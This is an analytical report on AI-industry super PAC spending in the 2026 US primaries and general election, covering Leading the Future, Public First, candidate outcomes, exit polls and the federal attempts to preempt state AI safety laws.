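Bean and Jackson were both former members of Congress trying to return in Democratic strongholds around Chicago. Neither was an incumbent and both faced competitive fields, so their races were a better test than most of Leading the Future's spending. One of the two won, and the one on whom the network spent more lost. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) noted that the network had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones.

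Bean beat several opponents whom Fox News called "far-left". AI money may explain only part of the win. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports that cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups repeatedly sided with the AI super PACs in 2026, helping centrists against progressives in Democratic primaries. Committees funded by AIPAC's super PAC spent more than $16.1 million on the Illinois primaries and disclosed their donors only after the vote. Leading the Future spent far less, $2.6 million for its two candidates.

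### What the adverts said

Very few of the adverts in these races mentioned AI. American Mission presented Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". It came closest to the subject when it cited his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". In its advert for Steinmann, it promised that she would back law enforcement, make life more affordable and "promote and advance American innovation".

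In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, ran adverts praising Bean and Jackson for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In Oregon, an advert for Hoyle, another of its candidates, said she was "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". The Republican arm's adverts used Trump as a selling point and Think Big's did not mention him, although the same few donors paid for both.

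Public First did the same, portraying Foushee as a progressive who would fight immigration raids and hold Trump to account. In Utah, where it spent more than $950,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican, the advert quoted Trump: "Celeste Maloy will never let you down." Wieder writes in *'I got crushed'* that both networks largely avoided adverts about AI, with the Manhattan race as the big exception.

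A single-issue group can leave its issue out of its adverts because it needs voters only to elect its candidate and can use whatever message moves them. It considers policy earlier, when choosing whom to support. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told NBC News that the network makes this choice using a questionnaire and a review of each candidate's public record. The candidate can then see in FEC filings who paid for the adverts. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told The Texas Tribune that candidates usually take note of who spends on their behalf. Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long worked in the same way.

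The two networks probably had different reasons for leaving AI out of their adverts. A Leading the Future advert that praised a candidate for opposing state AI laws would have lost the candidate votes, because most voters are wary of AI. Public First's position is popular, but few people choose a member of Congress because of it. Its co-founder Brad Carson told NBC News that voters cared more about the cost of living and corruption than about AI.

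Candidates could therefore win with AI money without making any public promise about AI. Their voters have no pledge to hold them to, and the primary result doesn't show what those voters want from a federal law. If the winner changes position, the networks will also find it difficult to enforce a questionnaire that nobody else has seen.

### Almost every candidate won

CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries by the end of June. Jackson had lost, and the other two had not yet faced voters. Public First had entered 11 races and won all but Bores's. Some observers took records like these as evidence of power. Shaw (2026) wrote in April that the industry groups had won nearly every race they had put money into (*AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*).

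A group can win almost every time by backing candidates who would have won without it. Suppose a group backs 26 candidates and its adverts have no effect. Twenty are incumbents or clear favourites, each with a 98% chance of winning, and six are in closer races with a 70% chance each. The group should expect about 24 wins (19.6 plus 4.2), and it will get 25 or more nearly a third of the time. If the adverts were instead very effective and raised the chance in each close race to 85%, the expected total would rise by less than one win, to 24.7, and the group would get 25 or more about 62% of the time.

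So Leading the Future's record of 25 wins in the 26 races already decided would be only about twice as likely if its adverts were very effective as if they were useless. The percentages are invented, but the real list also included many likely winners. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* names 14 Democrats whom Think Big had spent money supporting by September, nine of them sitting members of Congress. Leading the Future's choices for the Senate included Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both of whom Fox News described as front-runners with Trump's endorsement.

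Other endorsers' win rates also depend partly on which candidates they choose. Nightingale's *118 Trump-backed candidates undefeated in 2026 primaries so far* reported a Fox News count in which all 118 candidates Trump had endorsed for governor or Congress had won. His endorsement is valuable, but many of the candidates he endorsed faced no serious opponent. Progressive groups take more risks. FiftyPlusOne counted 51 non-incumbents endorsed by at least one such group, and 28 of them (55%) won or advanced. That lower rate could reflect harder races as easily as weaker support.

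In Montana, American Mission spent $877,000 supporting Aaron Flint, who beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. "I got crushed," Olszewski told Wieder, saying that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such sums. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, and 30 points is a very large margin for one group's adverts to produce. The money may have widened what would already have been a comfortable win.

The more useful cases are races that were still open when the money arrived, and there were few of these outside New York. The networks spent the largest part of their money on one risky race and spread the rest over many candidates, a large share of whom were already likely to win. Sledge calculates that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and that most of it went to races in doubt, but $21.3 million of the total went to the Bores race. Sledge's claim would still be true if only about $4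 million of the remaining $29.4 million had gone to uncertain races, so it is compatible with the networks mostly backing favourites elsewhere.

### Safe seats and the balance between parties

At the end of September, the New York Times published an analysis of the four super PACs that do most of the two networks' spending. According to Truthout's summary, it found $52.6 million of spending in safe seats. The four super PACs had spent $28 million to back 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million to back 30 Republicans, and their candidates almost always won.

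The Manhattan primary showed that a candidate can be at risk even in a safe seat, and that race accounts for about 40% of the $52.6 million. Most of the rest is easier to explain as an investment in people who would probably be in Congress in January and could stay there for years. The Times described part of the spending as an effort to win favour with front-runners who would make decisions that matter to AI companies.

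The tilt towards Democrats also comes mostly from the Bores race. Of the $21.3 million that the two networks spent on him, about $8 million went to Leading the Future's attacks. That leaves about $13 million in his support, somewhat less than WYSU's count implied. The other 20 Democrats received about $15 million, or $750,000 each, while the 30 Republicans averaged about $630,000. Outside that race, Republicans therefore received more in total than Democrats, but somewhat less per candidate.

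Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits", people who already agreed with the donors. He added that new members may have little influence and that much depends on which party has the majority and which committees they join. This makes Republican newcomers like Gober and Steinmann less useful to the donors, and senior Democrats more useful.

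### The House Democrats' AI commission

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, announced a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025. In September 2026 he cited it as proof that his party was preparing an "aggressive framework" for AI. The commission became more influential when Democrats won back Congress in November. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported from campaign finance records that AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors had given the commission's members outsized support. Truthout republished the report as *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*.

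| Member | Reported AI-linked support | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, co-chair | $1.6 million of adverts in her primary | Public First |
| Josh Gottheimer, co-chair | An endorsement without spending from one network, television adverts praising him from the other, and a modest gift from OpenAI's lead congressional lobbyist | Both |
| Ted Lieu, co-chair | None listed | Neither |
| Zoe Lofgren, ex officio co-chair | $44,000 to her fundraising committee and $14,000 to her campaign from the investor Ron Conway and his wife | Neither |
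| Frank Pallone, ex officio co-chair | None listed | Neither |

The Lever's claim that the commission is "filled with" such members goes too far, because only two of the five had help from either network. Conway had also backed Leading the Future, but his gifts to Lofgren were ordinary capped donations from a rich supporter of Democrats. The phrase "AI-linked" also hides which side the money came from. Foushee's support came from a network that wants stricter rules, so any influence it had should push her towards them. Leading the Future's endorsement of Gottheimer is the clearer case of courting someone with power over legislation, because he had no primary opponent and did not need help to win. It also exposed him to criticism, including Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), which asked him and four other Democrats to disavow the endorsement.

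Jeffries chose the commission's members before the networks' 2026 spending, so that spending cannot have put Foushee or Gottheimer on it, and it did not create their views. Sludge (2025) reported in the week of the announcement that Gottheimer held shares worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology companies that were pushing to block state AI laws. The American Prospect added that he was a former Microsoft executive and had already received significant support from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network. Critics had called the commission too friendly to the industry before either AI network had spent anything on its members.

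Donation records cannot show whether the support changed what the commission would propose, but one early decision gives a little evidence. In June 2026 the three co-chairs rejected a bipartisan draft AI bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican whom Leading the Future was also backing. They said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House AI Commission, 2026). Gottheimer signed the statement although Leading the Future had endorsed him. Public First's support could in principle have encouraged Foushee to sign, but Lieu, who had no reported help from either network, signed too.

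## The November 2026 general election

Both networks had spent most of their money before the general election campaign began. They then held back, although in July Axios had taken their filings as a sign that the biggest spending might still lie ahead. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that, by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

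HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises Sledge's analysis, gives the sums behind that figure. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and Public First, which had started only a few days earlier, had spent $1.1 million. About 31% of Leading the Future's general election money, or $2.3 million, went to races that the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne rated as competitive, mainly because the network was supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. That $2.3 million is about 4% of the two networks' total spending, including the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Public First's adverts would account for the rest of the figure.

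UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a much higher figure from CNBC for the general election up to 20 October, nearly $15 million. CNBC counted safe seats as well as contested ones. It must also have included groups outside the two networks, because it attributed $6.9 million to supporters of stronger safeguards although Public First had spent almost nothing on the general election. Even on this broader count, about 74% of the money went to primaries.

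Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, roughly a quarter of its total. This estimate is the difference between its total spending by late November, which was $37.3 million according to Citation Needed's ledger, and its primary spending. TechCrunch put the primary figure at $27.38 million, as summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

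### Why the networks held back

The campaign finance and industry observers whom Sledge interviewed thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become, as anger grew over data centres and the threat to jobs. He suggests that the Manhattan primary led the industry to keep a lower profile. Leading the Future's own explanation, according to TechCrunch, is that money has more effect in primaries, where adverts can make a candidate known and shape their approach to AI policy.

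Both explanations are plausible, but unpopularity can't fully explain the delay, because Public First's position was popular and it waited even longer to spend on the general election. The networks also had a reason to wait that neither gave. Helping a candidate in a contested general election means taking a side on which party controls Congress, and both networks needed votes from both parties. With Democrats gaining ground, spending on endangered Republicans could have antagonized the people about to run the committees.

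On 16 September, Leading the Future announced a $2 million advertising campaign for Republican Senate candidates in states such as Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. These states usually elect Republicans, so the network probably expected its candidates to win.

### The two networks' records

NDTV Profit published the fullest tally a few days after the vote.

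| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% to 90%, depending on those two races | 59% |

One uncalled race was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The final count must be between 41 and 43. The other five candidates are probably Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary in Illinois, and four who lost in November: Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Jimmy Gomez in California.

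The spending totals are also provisional, because the committees' first reports after the election were not due until 3 December. Adverts that count as independent expenditures made up only $37.3 million of Leading the Future's $54 million. Overheads and help for candidates for state office could explain much of the difference. NDTV Profit reports that the network had announced $140 million in commitments, so it spent well under half of that.

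As in the primaries, Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects the seats it chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that crypto super PACs chose seats the same way. Results were much worse in contested races. By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had taken a side, and that side had lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). That count combines the two industries, and most of the losing side's money came from crypto groups in the Ohio Senate race.

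Public First backed fewer candidates than Leading the Future but took more risks with them. Its losing candidates included Alex Bores and Rhett Marques, a Republican on whom it had spent $960,000 in the primary for Alabama's 2nd district. The Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, beat Marques even though the legislature had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. The 59% figure therefore doesn't mean that Public First's adverts worked less well than Leading the Future's.

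### Darline Graham in South Carolina

President Trump, who had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, handpicked Graham for the state's Senate race, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran on a technology agenda that included phone-free schools and more protection for children online. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, and Andrews will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades.

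Two of Leading the Future's committees, American Mission and Building the Future, supported Graham, but published totals for their spending differ. White reports nearly $4.1 million across Graham's primary runoff and the general election, and NDTV Profit also reports $4.1 million. TechCrunch and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, report $4.8 million.

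The higher figure is probably more accurate. American Mission spent more than $2 million on Graham, and Building the Future spent $2.5 million on all its adverts. If nearly all of that $2.5 million was spent on her, the two committees spent at least $4.5 million. The lower total may leave out one committee's last purchases.

Brad Carson of Public First said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". That conclusion depends on how Graham would have done without the money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Building the Future entered the race in the final weeks, as the seat looked increasingly at risk. The network spent heavily because Graham was already in trouble, so her defeat is weak evidence that its adverts hurt her, and they may even have narrowed the gap.

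Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups spent very little. White lists only $81,000 of AI money in Kansas, all from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks. The factors that lost Republicans the Kansas seat probably hurt them in South Carolina too. Andrews's attacks on data centres may have hurt them further, but comparing the two states cannot show by how much.

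### Flint, Buckhout and Gomez

Aaron Flint lost in Montana's 1st district, where the race was still too close to call the morning after the vote. Stan puts American Mission's spending on him at $590,428, less than the $877,000 Wieder reported for the primary. The lower figure may cover only one stage of the race.

Guardrails Alliance advertised against Flint and Gomez, but the two summaries of TechCrunch's report disagree about the cost. UA.News reports more than $1 million for both races together, while the Daily Caller News Foundation reports more than $1 million for each. The smaller sum fits better with the group's October plan to spend $1.2 million against three candidates.

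In North Carolina's 1st district, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat. Leading the Future had backed Buckhout but spent only on the primary there, so her defeat does not show whether its adverts work in a general election.

Gomez's defeat is harder to explain by the national mood. He was a sitting Democrat in a year when Democrats did well, and he lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a challenger from his left whom Guardrails Alliance also supported with $300,000. The group can make its best case here that campaigning against AI money decided a race, but a left-wing challenger in a Los Angeles district could have won on other issues, including Gomez's record.

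### The authors of two state AI laws

Leading the Future helped keep Bores out of Congress, but two other state legislators who had written AI laws won seats. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, won with the help of $3 million that Public First had transferred to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who had promoted AI laws in Colorado's legislature and made them central to his campaign, unseated Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th district. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary.

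Rutinel's win is better evidence that a sponsor of AI rules can win a competitive race, although the national swing also helped him. It doesn't show whether such a candidate can withstand an industry attack, because Leading the Future apparently attacked neither man. The $8.2 million it spent against Bores accounts for all the hostile advertising in Citation Needed's ledger.

This makes the threat to other legislators less convincing than it was in June. Leading the Future had said it would make an example of one author of a strict state law, but it then left two others alone. Perhaps Wiener looked too strong to beat, and attacking Rutinel would have helped a Republican in one of the year's closest House races. But a legislator who watched all three contests would have reason to think that the network chooses its races carefully and no longer wants another like the one in Manhattan.

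Rutinel and Wiener will also know more about AI policy than most new members. They have negotiated over AI rules with companies and governors, the kind of experience Public First had wanted Bores to bring to the House.

### Winners who disagreed with their backers

In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor. Donalds came to support state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose, the clearest case of a candidate disagreeing with the network after receiving its support. The office matters to the network because a governor can sign or veto the state laws it wants Congress to override.

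The other cases are less clear. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" so that AI develops carefully and transparently. He also said AI could cure cancer but could "destroy our kids". NDTV Profit presents these remarks as a sign that he may not support the network's agenda, but Leading the Future says it wants a national framework with guardrails too. McAdams and the network would clearly disagree only if he voted for mandatory testing or against preemption.

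Representative Nathaniel Moran, the co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act whom Leading the Future backed, is now a co-chair of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members. The caucus's members plan to help write AI bills and assess the causes of AI malfunctions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Other candidates took positions closer to those of their backers. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support from Leading the Future, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal law. Valerie Foushee, whom the rival group Public First had helped in her primary, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal technical standards for generative AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill that comes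 closest to what the group wants because it deals with evaluating AI systems, specifically for nuclear-related risks.

Statements like these are an imperfect guide to how members will vote. Most of the winners in safe seats had said little about AI before the election, and they can favour both innovation and safeguards without political risk.

### Small sums beside Musk's

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent together. According to The Straits Times, $205 million of it went to Texas to try to elect the Republican Ken Paxton to the Senate. Miller and colleagues put Musk's spending on Texas Republicans at about $224 million, which may include other races. Paxton lost to the Democrat, James Talarico. Musk owns an AI company, but he spent this money supporting Republicans, so it is a poor measure of industry spending on AI policy.

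The Republican Party and three super PACs tied to Trump or to congressional leaders raised $2.1 billion, and their Democratic counterparts raised $1.4 billion. The two AI networks' $117 million equals about 3% of the combined total. AI money is therefore unlikely to have decided which party controls Congress, though it could have mattered in a primary where few others were spending.

Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the elections, mainly to help Republicans, who lost Congress. Of that, $50 million went to Leading the Future, and the other $66 million went to causes where AI was at most one issue among several.

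### What voters told the exit polls

In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good to society. More than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The Daily Caller News Foundation puts the figure at 56%, combining voters who called the issue "crucial" with those who called it "a major factor".

Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. In a CNBC survey before the election, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% did not. In the same survey, 63% said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of home.

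The ballot measures are strong evidence about data centres, because voters were deciding on that question alone. The 56% is weaker evidence. The question combined AI and data centres, so the answer does not separate people angry about electricity bills from people afraid of losing control of AI. Voters could also call several issues a major factor, so the answer does not show how AI compared with the cost of living. And people often explain a vote after they have made it, so someone who voted Democratic because of petrol prices might agree that AI mattered too.

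Earlier surveys that asked voters to rank issues gave a different result. The Blue Rose Research survey placed AI 29th of 39, and HR NEWS wrote just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Opinion may have shifted in the autumn after a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks, but a rise from 29th place to a decisive issue within months would be unusual.

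### The national swing

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters were also angry about rising prices and the war in Iran. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the result an "extinction-level event" for his party. Republicans lost in places with a lot of AI money, a little or none.

They also lost regardless of which AI network supported them. Leading the Future's Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost, and so did Public First's Marques. During the primaries in Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future had spent $310,000 on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First had spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won the general election. Singer would have had the advantage if voters had mainly been choosing the candidate whose backers wanted stricter AI rules, but few voters could have known who was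 behind either candidate, and party was a far stronger cue.

But AI may have helped cause the swing. Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, both campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's promise to "beat China" on AI had not worked where it needed to. If she is right, adjusting each race for the swing would also remove some of AI's effect.

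A better test would compare how far similar districts with and without a fight over a local data centre moved since 2024. That would still measure the effect of data centres, not of views on testing frontier models. The election gave much less evidence about those views because candidates and voters argued about testing far less.

### The new majorities

As of 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and held the Senate 56 to 44. Hakeem Jeffries was set to become speaker in January, and Senate Democrats had re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader. Democrats also took six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress on AI, which would produce more of the state laws that Leading the Future wants to override.

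A Democratic bill would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Many of the network's riskier candidates lost, but it keeps some of its influence because the safe-seat Republicans it supported are among those whose votes or opposition could matter. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. That may be true in a swing state, but less so for a Republican senator who mainly worries about a primary.

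Democrats had not yet settled how to organise their work on AI. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. According to a Semafor report in November, several Democrats in line to chair committees opposed such a panel because it could take power away from them. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not said where he stands. Lori Trahan was already rewriting the main House bill on frontier AI.

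### What the groups plan next

Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 campaign, and its super PACs probably have more than $20 million left. Raising more could be difficult because the Brockmans and Conway have stepped back, leaving Andreessen and Horowitz as the network's only remaining large donors. Conway has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

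Public First is also planning for the 2028 presidential race, and Carson told Miller and colleagues that AI safety will be a litmus test that year for politicians of both parties. Guardrails Alliance says it will keep opposing candidates backed by the AI industry. A candidate who accepts Leading the Future's help in 2028 can therefore expect that support to become an issue in the race, even if the adverts never mention AI.

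## The attempts to override state AI laws

Marc Andreessen argued for federal preemption of state AI laws before he funded the super PAC Leading the Future. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried five times to stop states from regulating AI, but none of the attempts produced a statute. The attempt that came closest failed eight weeks before the super PAC launched.

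### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a 450-word section on AI. The section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems, except laws that made AI easier to deploy (Tuquero, 2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the section was there.

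The ban covered state laws regulating AI models themselves. It would have blocked the requirements for safety plans and incident reports that New York's legislature approved a few weeks later, and those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law that autumn. It included no federal requirements to replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum" across many areas of technology policy.

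The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions from budget bills if they mainly concern something other than the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband grants. The Senate version restricted only states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On that reading, California could have refused the money and kept regulating. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the loose drafting probably put at stake the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme, which few states could have turned down.

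Opponents from both parties included 260 state legislators, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide and has sued its maker, wrote that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators worried about their own states' AI laws and about the grants. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee in a letter against the clause, according to techyes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*.

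The weekend before the vote, Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would have cut the term to five years and exempted child-safety laws and a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. She accepted, then backed out. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the text could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the whole section, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025.

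That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The real margin may have been very small. Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the clause. Four had openly opposed it: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine. If every other Republican had voted to keep the clause, Blackburn's change of mind would have decided the vote.

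The industry lost despite its access. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman and Andreessen also supported it, according to Bellan's *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (2025). Election money played no visible part on the other side. Public First did not yet exist, and it advertised for Blackburn's campaign for governor seven months after she had cast the vote it liked.

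### The defence bill

Preemption would in practice need 60 Senate votes unless it was part of a budget bill. Supporters therefore looked for a bill that Congress had to pass anyway and chose the annual defence bill. House Republican leaders were reportedly considering this by 17 November 2025, and the next day President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

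By this point, California had enacted a frontier-model law, SB 53. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, cited it in a 26 November letter opposing the plan (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). A clause like the one proposed in the summer would have suspended SB 53 only weeks after it became law.

This was also the first attempt with Leading the Future's money behind it. In the autumn the network had set up its nonprofit, Build American AI, to run adverts on the industry's legislative agenda, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described them. On 24 November it began its $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy. Congress left the provision out of the bill in December. NOTUS attributes both of the year's failures to bipartisan opposition. The campaign had run for only a couple of weeks, so it was a poor test of what adverts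 can do, and no legislator had yet won or lost a primary with the network's help.

### An order that cannot repeal a state law

The White House had shelved a draft executive order while the defence bill was still an option, and revived it when that failed, according to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave instructions to federal officials:

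- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states part of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its powers override state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

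None of this cancelled a state law, which only Congress or a court could do, but it did threaten rules on frontier models. The Commerce list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly impose disclosure duties, so both were candidates. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and government purchasing. The exemptions did not include frontier safety, although the advisers could add other topics.

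While the order was still a draft, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* pointed out its weakness: the Justice Department normally argues preemption after Congress has set a clear standard, and Congress had set none. Eight days after Trump signed the order, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

Political pressure worked better than the threat of a lawsuit. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable" bill, which then died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bills often die in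 a second chamber, but a letter from the White House of a president of the same party probably mattered. Fiefia still won his June primary against a sitting state senator, with 69.5% of the vote.

### A framework and a proposed statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had ordered. The framework had no legal force, but it called for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". If Congress had enacted preemption on the order's terms, states could have kept their requirements to publish safety plans only if those requirements did not conflict with that aim. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

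On 1 July, nearly four months after the deadline in the order, the FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) reasoned that a company that secretly steers its AI towards ideological ends may be deceiving consumers, and that a state law requiring such steering is therefore "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

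The commissioners' example was Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, which the state had already replaced in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The statement would barely affect rules on frontier models. A duty to report an incident does not change what a model tells its users, and the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks raises no issue for the FTC. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had left alone. By late November the statement was still a proposal.

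### What the money paid for

| Attempt | Legal force it would have had | Leading the Future network at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed 1 July 2025 | A statute | Did not exist |
| Defence bill, provision dropped December 2025 | A statute | About $50 million raised; issue campaign just begun |
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | Instructions to federal agencies | The same |
| Framework, 20 March 2026 | Advice to Congress | About $76 million raised; first primaries over |
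| FTC statement, 1 July 2026 | One agency's reading of an existing law | Alex Bores had lost his primary a week earlier |

The attempts became legally weaker as the network's money grew, but this does not show that the spending backfired. After July 2025, supporters had lost their best chance to pass preemption with a simple majority, and the White House turned to orders and statements because Congress would not act. No preemption measure is known to have advanced in Congress because of the network's spending.

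Build American AI was more specific about what it wanted than Leading the Future, which spoke of a "national framework". Its director, Nathan Leamer, confirmed in November 2025 that the group supported preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI, pointing to existing laws such as those against fraud, according to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. In January 2026 Leamer signed a letter to Congress in favour of a "temporary federal preemption framework", organised by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026). The signatories wanted Congress to block state rules first and work out a lasting national approach afterwards.

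By late August the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash, but it was turning its attention to data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that it would spend millions defending them, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The $50 million is about twice what the network's own figures implied the nonprofit had raised by the end of 2025, so undisclosed donors probably gave heavily in 2026. That would put the whole network's receipts well above $100 million.

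Nobody can total what companies spent lobbying for preemption because their federal disclosure reports list the subjects they lobbied on but give only one sum for all of them. Trade groups also fought state bills one at a time, with mixed results. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Fifty rulebooks or none

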